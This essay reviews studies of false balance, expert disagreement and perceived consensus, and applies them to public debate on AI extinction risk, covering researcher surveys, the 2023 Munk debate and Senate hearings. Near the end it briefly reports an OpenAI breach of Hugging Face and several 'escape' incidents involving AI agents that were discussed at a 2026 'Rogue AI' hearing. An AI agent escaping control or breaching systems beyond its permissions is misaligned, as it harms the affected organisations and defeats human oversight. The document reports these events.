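Journalists often quote one expert on each side of a question. Critics call this false balance when the two sides get equal space even though most experts are on one side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that telling readers how many experts are on each side does not fully fix the problem.

In one of his studies, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and a table showing how a panel of leading economists had voted on it. Some participants also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. These were the four statements, in shortened form:

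| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Technology is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

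The comments made the economists seem more divided, mainly on the first two statements, with which nearly all of them agreed. People who read the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on those two statements to guide government policy.

Koehler asked participants how likely it was that two economists picked at random from the panel would share an opinion. They could have worked this out from the table. For the carbon tax, the chance is

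$$0.93^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.87$$

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35. Those who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between the statements with high and low agreement. But when he asked how many of 20 further economists would agree, the comments made no statistically significant difference. They may have affected readers' general impression of conflict more than the number they would give if pressed, although the study could have missed a small effect on the number too.

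Koehler found a similar pattern with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films and estimated its overall score. Those who also read an excerpt from the best and the worst review of each film were less able to tell films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them. The effect was modest in two versions of the experiment (*d* of 0.29 and 0.35) and larger in a third (0.59), in which participants had to rate every excerpt and so could not skip them.

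A quarrel on television is much harder to ignore than two sentences beside a table, and Koehler suggests that a video of experts debating might distort estimates more. His participants were also unlikely to have strong views on unnamed films or taxi prices, whereas people who already favour one camp in the AI dispute might find it easier to dismiss the other camp's expert.

Koehler offers several explanations. Two opposing comments may lead people to think in terms of two equal sides, or the conflict itself may make them feel uncertain. People are also bad at allowing for how somebody chose the evidence they see. He cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even though they knew he was unusually cruel.

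Telling readers where most experts stand reduces the distortion, even if it doesn't remove it. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, readers of a balanced article gave less weight to climate change deniers if a statement emphasised the broader consensus. Koehler also suggests testing whether it helps to quote experts in proportion to their numbers, for example nine on one side and one on the other. In *Science by social media*, Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2019) cite supporting evidence that seeing several scientists' individual opinions changed people's attitudes to climate change more than reading a percentage did.

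### Two guests on a panel

Viewers can reasonably infer something from a panel on which two experts disagree, but only if they know how the producer chose the guests. Suppose that 90% of experts hold a view and the producer picks two at random. The chance of getting one from each side is

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

If experts are evenly divided, the chance is

$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$$

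A split panel is therefore about 2.8 times as likely when experts are evenly divided. A viewer who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the probability of an even division at about 74%. Her estimate of the share of experts who hold the view falls from 70% to about 61%. At the rate Orchinik and colleagues measured for climate change, this would lower her own belief by about 2 points out of 100.

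If the producer always books one guest from each side, the chance of a split panel is 100% in both cases. The viewer then learns only that each side has at least one expert willing to appear, and her estimate should stay at 70%. Even a strong suspicion is enough to remove most of the effect. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the producer deliberately booked one of each and a 20% chance that he picked at random, the split panel is only 1.08 times as likely when experts are evenly divided:

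$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.50}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.18} \approx 1.08$$

Most producers who stage a debate choose guests who disagree, so viewers should usually infer almost nothing from the quarrel about how far experts agree. Koehler's readers knew he had deliberately chosen one comment from each side, but the comments still affected them.

Repetition makes the mistake worse. If each panel were a fresh random draw of experts, three split panels would multiply the odds that experts are evenly divided by about 21, raising the viewer's probability from 50% to 96%. But if producers keep booking the same people, the later panels add no evidence, because someone who has seen Yann LeCun argue with Geoffrey Hinton on three programmes has still heard from only two experts.

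Whether such a panel is false balance depends on the claim under discussion. Experts might be evenly divided about the chance of extinction but largely agree that AI companies need better security. A programme with one guest on each side would then represent expert opinion fairly on extinction but misrepresent it on security.

### Commenters and experts from other fields

Most replies to an expert on social media come from non-experts, and readers seem to treat them that way. Lewandowsky and colleagues had 393 Americans read a blog post that either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten comments that all took one side. They then asked them to estimate what share of the blog's readers agreed with the post and what share of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet.

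| Post | Comments | Estimated share of readers who agree with the post | Estimated share of scientists who blame humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the science | Accept it | 65% | 67% |
| Accepts the science | Reject it | 48% | 62% |
| Rejects the science | Accept it | 48% | 59% |
| Rejects the science | Reject it | 64% | 52% |

Ten comments under names like "Grand Poobah" changed people's estimates of support among readers by about 16 points. The comments changed estimates of support among scientists by only 4 to 6 points. This smaller effect was barely significant, and a second method of analysis did not confirm it. The post itself changed the estimates for scientists more, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

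By analogy, many angry replies to Hinton's warnings would make him seem unpopular with the public but not necessarily with other researchers. The replies might do more damage if the people who wrote them gave academic titles or said they worked in AI.

People also take some account of a critic's field. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 short news articles for *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*. In each, a scientist made a claim, such as that moonlit nights cause a species of bird to fly very high, and another professor called the findings debatable. The critic was either an expert on the subject (an evolutionary ecologist, in one case) or from another field (a microbiologist). In some versions, the critic also had a vested interest, such as a job at a company that the findings could hurt.

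Participants in all three experiments (105 students, 110 people online and 105 Australians) believed the claim less when the critic was an expert on the subject. The differences were small, between 0.3 and 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the third experiment, participants trusted a critic from another field far less than one from the right field (3.39 against 5.52), but they believed the original claim only slightly more when the critic was from another field (6.83 against 6.37).

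Van Antwerpen and colleagues conclude that even questionable critics can influence what people believe. Their results are compatible with this but do not prove it, because every article contained a critic. The microbiologist's objection may have lost little of its influence even though people did not trust him, or neither professor's objection may have had much influence to begin with. An experiment would need to include an article without a critic to distinguish between these explanations.

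Vested interests mattered less than expertise. Only the students believed the claim more when the critic had something to gain. The Australians trusted such a critic less (3.96 against 4.95) but did not detectably change their opinion of the claim. If people treat AI experts the same way, learning that LeCun runs an AI company would make them trust him less without making them believe the warnings he rejects. The expertise result suggests that people would give his objections slightly more weight than those of Steven Pinker, a psychologist, but both men are much better known than the invented professors.

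### How people explain expert disputes

People draw different conclusions from a dispute depending on why they think the experts disagree. Dieckmann and Johnson (2019), in *Why do scientists disagree?*, developed a questionnaire with 17 possible reasons and found that the reasons fell into three groups: scientists are incompetent or use poor procedures, they have interests or values at stake, or the question is complex and uncertain.

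Each explanation suggests something different about what experts outside the debate believe. A viewer who thinks one guest is incompetent can suppose that competent experts all agree with the other guest. If she thinks the question is hard, she should expect the whole field to be divided. If she blames self-interest, she needs to ask which other experts share that interest. Someone who thinks that LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction because of his company's interests might expect other company heads to agree with him and independent academics not to.

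People choose between these explanations partly based on what they already think of science. Dieckmann and Johnson found that political ideology and a tendency to believe in conspiracies influenced the choice, mostly through how credible people found science in general. Van Antwerpen and colleagues describe earlier survey research in which less educated people were more likely to blame incompetence, while more educated people tended to blame complexity, chance or bias. Those who said they knew a lot about the subject blamed bias in particular. People who follow the AI dispute closely may therefore be especially ready to believe accusations about motives.

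*Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, by Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, reports a 2017 survey of 3,367 people, including climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, and university students and alumni. Compared with the climate experts, the students and alumni thought that scientists disagreed more about climate change and that personal and institutional biases influenced climate research more. The experts have a reason to play down bias in their own field, but they are in a better position to know how much they disagree.

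The astrophysicists, who study cosmic rays, were more willing than climate scientists to acknowledge disagreement in their field and less quick to dismiss someone with an unusual view as a non-expert. Beebe and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty and missing data in cosmic-ray research, and to the pundits who pose as climate experts. Research on extinction from AI resembles both fields. Its data are even scarcer than those on cosmic rays, which should make experts tolerant of unusual views, but political and commercial pressure gives them reasons to suspect one another.

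### What an insult adds

An insult could raise or lower perceived consensus among experts. When LeCun calls Dario Amodei "completely deluded", a viewer might conclude that most experts dismiss Amodei as a crank, and so think that experts agree more than she had assumed. Or she might think that only a badly divided field would produce such a bitter argument, and conclude that they agree less.

By the Bayesian reasoning used for the panel, the direction in which insults shift her estimate of expert agreement depends on where she expects to hear them. Suppose again that she starts out thinking a 90-to-10 split and an even split are equally likely, and that she mistakes the panel for a random sample of experts. The threefold differences in the table are invented.

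| What she takes into account | Probability that experts are evenly divided |
|---|---|
| Only that the guests disagree | 74% |
| Also an insult, which she thinks three times as likely when one side is a small minority | 48% |
| Also an insult, which she thinks three times as likely when experts are evenly divided | 89% |
| Also an insult, which she thinks equally likely in both cases | 74% |

A viewer who takes an insult as a sign that its target is a crank can be misled, because a lone dissenter can just as easily call the majority deluded. She would then conclude that most experts agree with the dissenter when almost none do. If both guests insult each other, she has no way to tell which is the crank and will probably think that experts are divided.

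She might also attribute the insult to personal dislike, as readers of Tkotz and colleagues' uncivil article were more inclined to do, and leave her estimate unchanged.

The experiments on perceived consensus described here do not show which reaction is most common, because none of them compared rude with polite disagreement. Koehler varied whether readers saw opposing comments, not how polite they were. The critics in Van Antwerpen's experiment always objected in the same mild words, and Lewandowsky and colleagues kept every comment civil so that rudeness would not affect their results. Chinn and Hart did compare rude with polite disagreement, but they measured trust, and a person can change her estimate of how many scientists agree without changing how much she trusts them.

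An insult could also matter without changing a viewer's estimate of how many experts agree. In the study by Orchinik and colleagues, consensus tended to strengthen people's belief more when they took it as a sign of the scientists' skill. If a quarrel makes AI experts look spiteful or self-interested, a viewer could accept that 90% of them agree on something and still give their agreement less weight.

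## What AI experts believe, and what the public thinks they believe

A quarrel misleads people about AI experts only if it leaves them with a wrong idea of what the experts believe. Surveys measure AI researchers' opinions about human extinction reasonably well. There is little evidence about what the public thinks those opinions are, because pollsters mostly ask people for their own views on AI.

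### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). All had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these researchers, 1,321 estimated how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

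The median is the middle researcher's answer. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that a median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a disaster. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, ten imaginary researchers who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% would have almost the same median and mean, and four of them would have put the chance at 10% or more. In the real survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

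In the previous round of the survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, according to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* by AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton therefore each hold views that many other researchers share.

The answers also fit badly with the labels "doomer" and "booster". In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

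Critics doubt that the respondents were typical. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that those who were not worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Suppose that 45% of those who answered gave extinction at least a 10% chance, but that only 20% of those who did not answer would have done so. (Both figures are invented.) The true share would be

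$$0.15 \times 45\% + 0.85 \times 20\% \approx 24\%$$

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three questions and 10% for the other. This shows that the result does not depend much on the wording, but since the same pool of people answered all four questions, it does not show that they were typical or that they thought hard.

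Other answers suggest that the numbers are rough. In 2022 the median for extinction caused by humans failing to control AI was 10%, but the median for extinction caused by AI in any way was 5%, even though the second question covers the first. AI Impacts suggests this happened because different people answered the two questions and the median lay close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. In the 2023 combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116.

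Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Their respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, and it took about three. This error in predicting the speed of progress does not show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

### Newer surveys

Later surveys asked different questions. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by "a few powerful voices" reflects what researchers think. According to Tech Brew (2025), they collected the answers in summer 2024, and 54% of respondents said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater.

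Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* reports that only 3% of the researchers were most worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence when they described their worries in their own words. The title overstates this result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about a harm that is already happening. The 3% is therefore compatible with the 2023 results. It does suggest that Margaret Mitchell's priorities are closer to those of a typical researcher than the usual story of doomers against boosters implies.

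*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also found that many experts had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and suggests that this helps to explain the disagreement. But the experts' views could also explain their lack of exposure, because someone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to study it.

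In the newest survey result, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. Opinion may have changed, but the two surveys asked different questions, and people can want a slowdown for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

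None of these surveys replaces the 2023 estimates of the chance of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used them as its benchmark in November 2026, although AI had changed enormously since 2023.

### Why "consensus" is hard to define

The 97% figure for climate scientists concerns something that is already happening, whereas extinction from AI is a forecast of something that has never happened, so two researchers can agree on all the evidence and still give different probabilities. They may also be estimating different things. "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

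*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of extinction by researchers who have worked at leading AI companies:

| Researcher | Chance of extinction | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | More than 10% | Ten years | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving (formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | About 50% | None given | None given |
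| Marcus Williams (OpenAI) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Williams's figure, which looks the most alarming, depends on what governments and companies do. For example, if he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation, and that regulation would cut the danger to 10% (both numbers are invented), his overall estimate would be 40%, below Irving's.

The level of agreement also depends on who counts as an expert. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who publish AI research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of experts, includes economists as well as computer scientists. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academics generally remain somewhat more cautious about speculating than other AI researchers, because the field got a bad reputation from promises it could not keep. Specialists in AI safety have thought most about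 extinction, but many of them chose the subject because they were already worried. Neither they nor the researchers who publish ordinary AI papers are neutral judges of the risk.

Experts can also agree that a risk deserves attention without agreeing on its size. Most of Field's experts thought researchers should be concerned, and Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that experts do not agree on how likely a loss of control is, though they largely agreed that AI at the time was not capable enough to cause one. Whether AI experts have a "consensus" therefore depends on which of these claims a journalist asks about.

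### The 2023 statement and the 2026 letter

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), hundreds of leading researchers signed it, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind.

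The signatures on the statement show that concern about extinction was not confined to a fringe. But the statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Someone who is 99% sure that humanity will survive could still want governments to make the risk a priority, because a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July employee letter, is more specific about policy and less specific about the danger. It says that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,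 OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The number of signatories later reached 1,386.

The letter does not mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown. Someone who worried mainly about cyberattacks could sign it, as could someone who hoped nobody would ever need the tools. One signatory added that the plan would work only if it were international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The letter is good evidence that many people who build the most advanced AI want the option of slowing down. Only employees of AI companies signed, so it doesn't show what academics think.

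Neither document can show what share of experts agrees. A list of signatures gives a minimum number of supporters, but readers can't tell whether the people who didn't sign disagree, have no opinion or fear for their jobs. A survey with a low response rate has a similar weakness, but it does record "no" answers.

### What the public believes

In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. A September poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*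 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls measure people's own fears. Someone who thinks AI will destroy humanity may believe that most experts agree with her, or that most experts are too foolish to see the danger. To find out which, a pollster would have to ask her how many AI researchers she thinks hold a specific view, as climate pollsters do with climate scientists.

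The closest evidence is *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023), a June 2023 poll that asked American adults whether they agreed with the extinction statement, which had appeared a few days earlier. According to a follow-up survey, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% did. Many of those who disagreed said that other threats were more pressing, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The public, like the experts, can therefore disagree about priorities without disagreeing about the danger. But the poll measured whether people agreed with a statement that some experts signed, not whether they believed most experts agreed with it. The 59% figure also doesn't show whether the statement made anyone more concerned, which would require a comparison with people who had not read it.

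AI researchers may misjudge how much they agree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts ranged very widely. If specialists underestimate the disagreement in their own field, the public could easily do so too, though constant exposure to quarrels might instead lead people to overestimate it.

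People who ask a chatbot might get yet another estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 AI models answered a version of the 2023 question, and the figure in its title is twice the median researcher's. The models gave their own estimates, but a user could easily mistake such a number for the experts' view.

### How wide the gap is

The public is more worried about AI in general than experts are. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public about 71 possible developments in AI. On average, the public rated the risk at 34.7% and the experts at 19.3%. The experts also expected AI to be useful on balance (15.3%), whereas the public's average was slightly negative (−5.2%). A 2025 Pew Research Center comparison also found American AI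 experts far more optimistic than the public.

The gap on extinction is harder to measure. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, so the 53% in the YouGov poll cannot be compared directly with a median of 5%. An event at Harvard allows a closer comparison, because the organisers asked their audience almost the same question as the 2023 survey. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. But people who go to an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

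The two groups look much closer on policy. A majority of the researchers in Sandle's report favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and a majority of the public thinks AI is moving too fast.

None of this shows that quarrels caused the gap. Most Americans already agreed with the extinction statement in June 2023, before Andrew Ng, LeCun and Hinton argued in public that autumn. Warnings from AI companies may have frightened people more than any argument between experts.

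Quarrels could still mislead people about how expert opinion is distributed. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A viewer who heard only these two and averaged their estimates would get about 50%. She would be right that experts disagree, but would miss the large group who think extinction is unlikely but still worth preventing.

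An experiment like the climate ones could test whether correcting her picture of expert opinion changes her concern, but the result would depend on which fact the researchers told her. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity would probably be reassured to learn that the typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5%. She might become more alarmed if she learned that, in the same survey, at least a third of AI researchers saw a one-in-ten chance of something as bad as extinction.

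## Staged debates and legislative hearings

In most of the experiments described so far, participants read about a quarrel. At a staged debate or a legislative hearing, the audience sees the experts' faces and hears their voices, and an expert who insults someone may have to do it in that person's presence.

### Rudeness on television

For *The New Videomalaise*, Mutz and Reeves (2005) hired two actors to play Bob Lindzey and Neil Scott, candidates for Congress who discuss four issues, such as free trade, on a mock talk show. The actors filmed each discussion twice, reading the same arguments from a teleprompter. In the polite version they waited for each other to finish and said things like "I don't disagree with all of your points, Bob". In the rude version they interrupted, raised their voices, rolled their eyes and added remarks such as "You're really missing the point here Neil". This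 rudeness is mild for political television, and much milder than calling someone deluded.

The table shows how 20 minutes of the rude version changed viewers' answers compared with the polite version. The effect sizes are converted from the statistics Mutz and Reeves report.

| Outcome | Effect of rudeness (*d*) | Viewers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in politicians | −0.80 | 67 |
| Trust in Congress | −0.61 | 67 |
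| Trust in the American system of government | −0.44 | 67 |
| How entertaining the programme was | +0.71 | 120 |
| How informative it was | About 0 | 120 |

The estimates for trust are rough because the experiment had only 67 viewers. The true effect on trust in politicians could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.3, and the effect on trust in the system of government would not be statistically significant in a standard two-sided test. But a second experiment, with 155 people and partly different issues, also found that rudeness lowered all three kinds of trust.

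The second experiment included a control group that watched a video about basketball free throws. This group trusted politics significantly more than viewers of the rude debate did, and about as much as viewers of the polite one. So rudeness lowered trust, but polite disagreement apparently did not. This fits Skytte's results for politicians but not Chinn and Hart's for scientists, so the effect of a debate about AI could depend on whether viewers see the speakers as scientists or as advocates.

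Viewers of the rude debate trusted Congress less than viewers of the polite version, even though neither candidate had ever served in it, but the two groups rated the candidates about the same. The similar ratings are some evidence against the view that incivility harms the attacker. One possible reason for them is that both men were rude, so viewers had no polite rival to compare them with. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest drop in ratings. With about 60 people per version, it had a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3.

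Mutz and Reeves think viewers react to a rude debate on television as they would to an argument in the same room. In a third experiment, they measured the skin conductance of 16 people, which rises with emotional arousal. It was higher during rude exchanges than during polite ones. In the first experiment, people who dislike conflict in their own lives lost the most trust, while those who enjoy an argument trusted politics slightly more after watching the rude version.

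Televised rudeness may do less harm than the experiment suggests because real viewers choose their programmes, as the political science site Good Authority points out. People who enjoy arguments are probably more likely to watch them. The groups no longer differed detectably in trust when interviewers phoned participants about a month later, although only about 60% had agreed to a call. Mutz and Reeves suspect that repeated exposure keeps trust low, but they did not test this.

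### Close-ups

Television also brings viewers closer to a quarrel than they would normally stand. According to research that Mutz and Reeves cite, Americans consider more than 12 feet an appropriate distance from a public figure, but cameras tend to move in as an argument intensifies. They describe an older experiment in which a stranger sat unusually close to participants, who liked him more than usual if he seemed to share their attitudes and disliked him more if he did not.

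In *Effects of "In-Your-Face" Television Discourse on Perceptions of a Legitimate Opposition*, Mutz (2007) reported a series of experiments on televised political debates. Television made people more aware of the reasons behind views they opposed, but incivility and close-ups made those views seem less legitimate, meaning less like something a reasonable person could believe.

Seeing an opposing view as legitimate is different from trusting the speaker or being persuaded. Someone who fears extinction from AI might watch LeCun argue and learn why he thinks engineers can make AI safe. If the camera shows him sneering in close-up, she may still remember his argument and consider him an expert, but decide that only a fool or someone loyal to his company could believe it. That could make her less willing to compromise on regulation, even if her estimate of the danger stayed the same. This is an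 inference from debates between politicians.

### Experts who argue both sides

A formal debate gives each expert one side to defend. Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2017), in *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?*, tested whether this division affects trust. They had 150 university students read a written discussion between two experts on computer use in childhood. In one version, one expert gave all the arguments for it and the other gave all the arguments against. In the other, both experts gave arguments on both sides, and readers trusted them more.

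An expert who admits a point against his own position may seem less like a salesman. He also gives readers reason to think he would have told them if the evidence had been against him. The discussion was written and its topic was not very heated, so the effect could be weaker on a stage where the audience wants a winner.

If it does carry over, a debate's format could reduce trust in experts somewhat before anyone is rude. An AI researcher can partly avoid this by conceding a point. LeCun called chatbots like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" in an interview recorded just before the debate described next and published by the Canadian news site The Hub (2023). He added that he did not expect them to reach human-level intelligence, so the concession did not weaken his case.

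### The Munk Debate on AI

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated in Toronto whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led a public call to pause AI research, argued that it does. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google), argued that it does not.

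LeCun seems to have been milder in Toronto than in the press. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had quoted him calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous". In his interview with The Hub, he called Bengio "my friend" and Geoffrey Hinton "an old friend", but dismissed the sudden arrival of superintelligence as science fiction. Tegmark, in his own interview, complained about "snarky dismissal" of people who worry.

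The best account of the debate's tone is von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), though he says he is "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark. He describes them as always polite, LeCun as attacking nobody, and Mitchell as arrogantly dismissive because she called Bengio and Tegmark's fears "ungrounded speculations". By the definitions used here, her phrase criticises a claim and is only mildly rude.

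Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because the audience moved slightly towards them:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

The audience cast its two votes by different methods. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, the audience first voted by phone after scanning a code. The system failed at the end, so the moderator asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw, and promised to email a ballot to every ticket buyer. Von Wendt notes that outsiders do not know how many people replied.

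Uneven replies alone could have produced the result. Suppose that 1,000 people attended and none of them changed their minds, so that 670 still saw a threat and 330 did not. If 50% of the first group and 57% of the second returned their ballots (invented figures), the share who saw a threat would be

$$\frac{335}{335 + 188} \approx 64\%$$

Many people could also have changed their minds despite the small swing. In a note six days later, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience had done so. But the result would also have moved by 3 points if 23% of the audience had switched, 13% one way and 10% the other. Before the debate, 92% had said they were open to changing their minds.

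Even a perfect count could not have isolated the effect of tone, because the audience saw only one version of the debate, in which tone, arguments, fame and speaking skill all varied together. To separate these effects, the organisers would have had to run the same debate with a more courteous Mitchell before a similar audience. People also voted on the resolution, not the speakers, so the vote could not measure any damage Mitchell's manner did to her credibility.

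Audience members may also have interpreted the resolution differently. According to Video Highlight, one speaker said in the closing statements that they could vote for it without being certain, as long as they thought there was some chance of disaster. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably have voted either way, and could have changed her vote without changing her estimate.

Von Wendt suggests that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look moderate, which helped their side but hurt her reputation. A commenter on his article replied that audiences like confidence and that Mitchell had probably gained from it. Neither has evidence beyond his own impression. Von Wendt came to think better of LeCun because LeCun acknowledged how powerful advanced AI could be. This fits the finding on experts who concede a point.

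Debates can also leave attentive viewers with the wrong facts. Von Wendt initially reported that Bengio had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI.

A debate's result can depend heavily on who votes. In another AI debate, Vice reports that 59% of the people in the room ended up supporting a motion sceptical of AI, compared with 40% of online voters. Only 57 online voters supported it, but the 19-point gap is still far larger than the 3-point swing in Toronto.

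### Who speaks at a hearing

At a hearing, legislators control who speaks and about what. In the US Senate, the majority party on a committee normally chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority party chooses the rest. Each witness usually gives a five-minute statement, and senators then take turns asking questions. A senator can insult a witness, but witnesses rarely question senators or one another, so experts who disagree mostly respond to each other by answering senators' questions.

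At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the critic Gary Marcus testified beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Marcus remarked that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear about AI was. The challenge was personal but polite, and the chairman immediately invited Altman to answer. At a second hearing in July, the witnesses were Bengio, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. All three took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, so they had little to quarrel about.

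Witnesses can also agree on policy while disagreeing about which dangers matter most. In September 2024 Margaret Mitchell, who prioritizes AI's present harms, testified alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was more concerned about what advanced AI might do. Both wanted more oversight of AI companies.

Legislators can choose experts for private meetings too. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had invited senators of both parties to hear Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Hinton and Tegmark both fear that AI could end humanity. Senators who heard only this panel could overestimate how far experts agree, which is the opposite problem from false balance.

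### The autumn 2026 hearings

The breach led to a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation. The witnesses included Paul Ohm, a law professor, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, criticised AI companies harshly but without insults. He said he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, and he called the companies' plan to automate AI research "a recipe for disaster". He compared the outside investigation of the breach to a visit to Jurassic Park in which investigators may ask about one dead worker but not the other dinosaur escapes. Senators could check the basis for the joke. METR, which investigated,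 had six days on site and could look into only one of several incidents.

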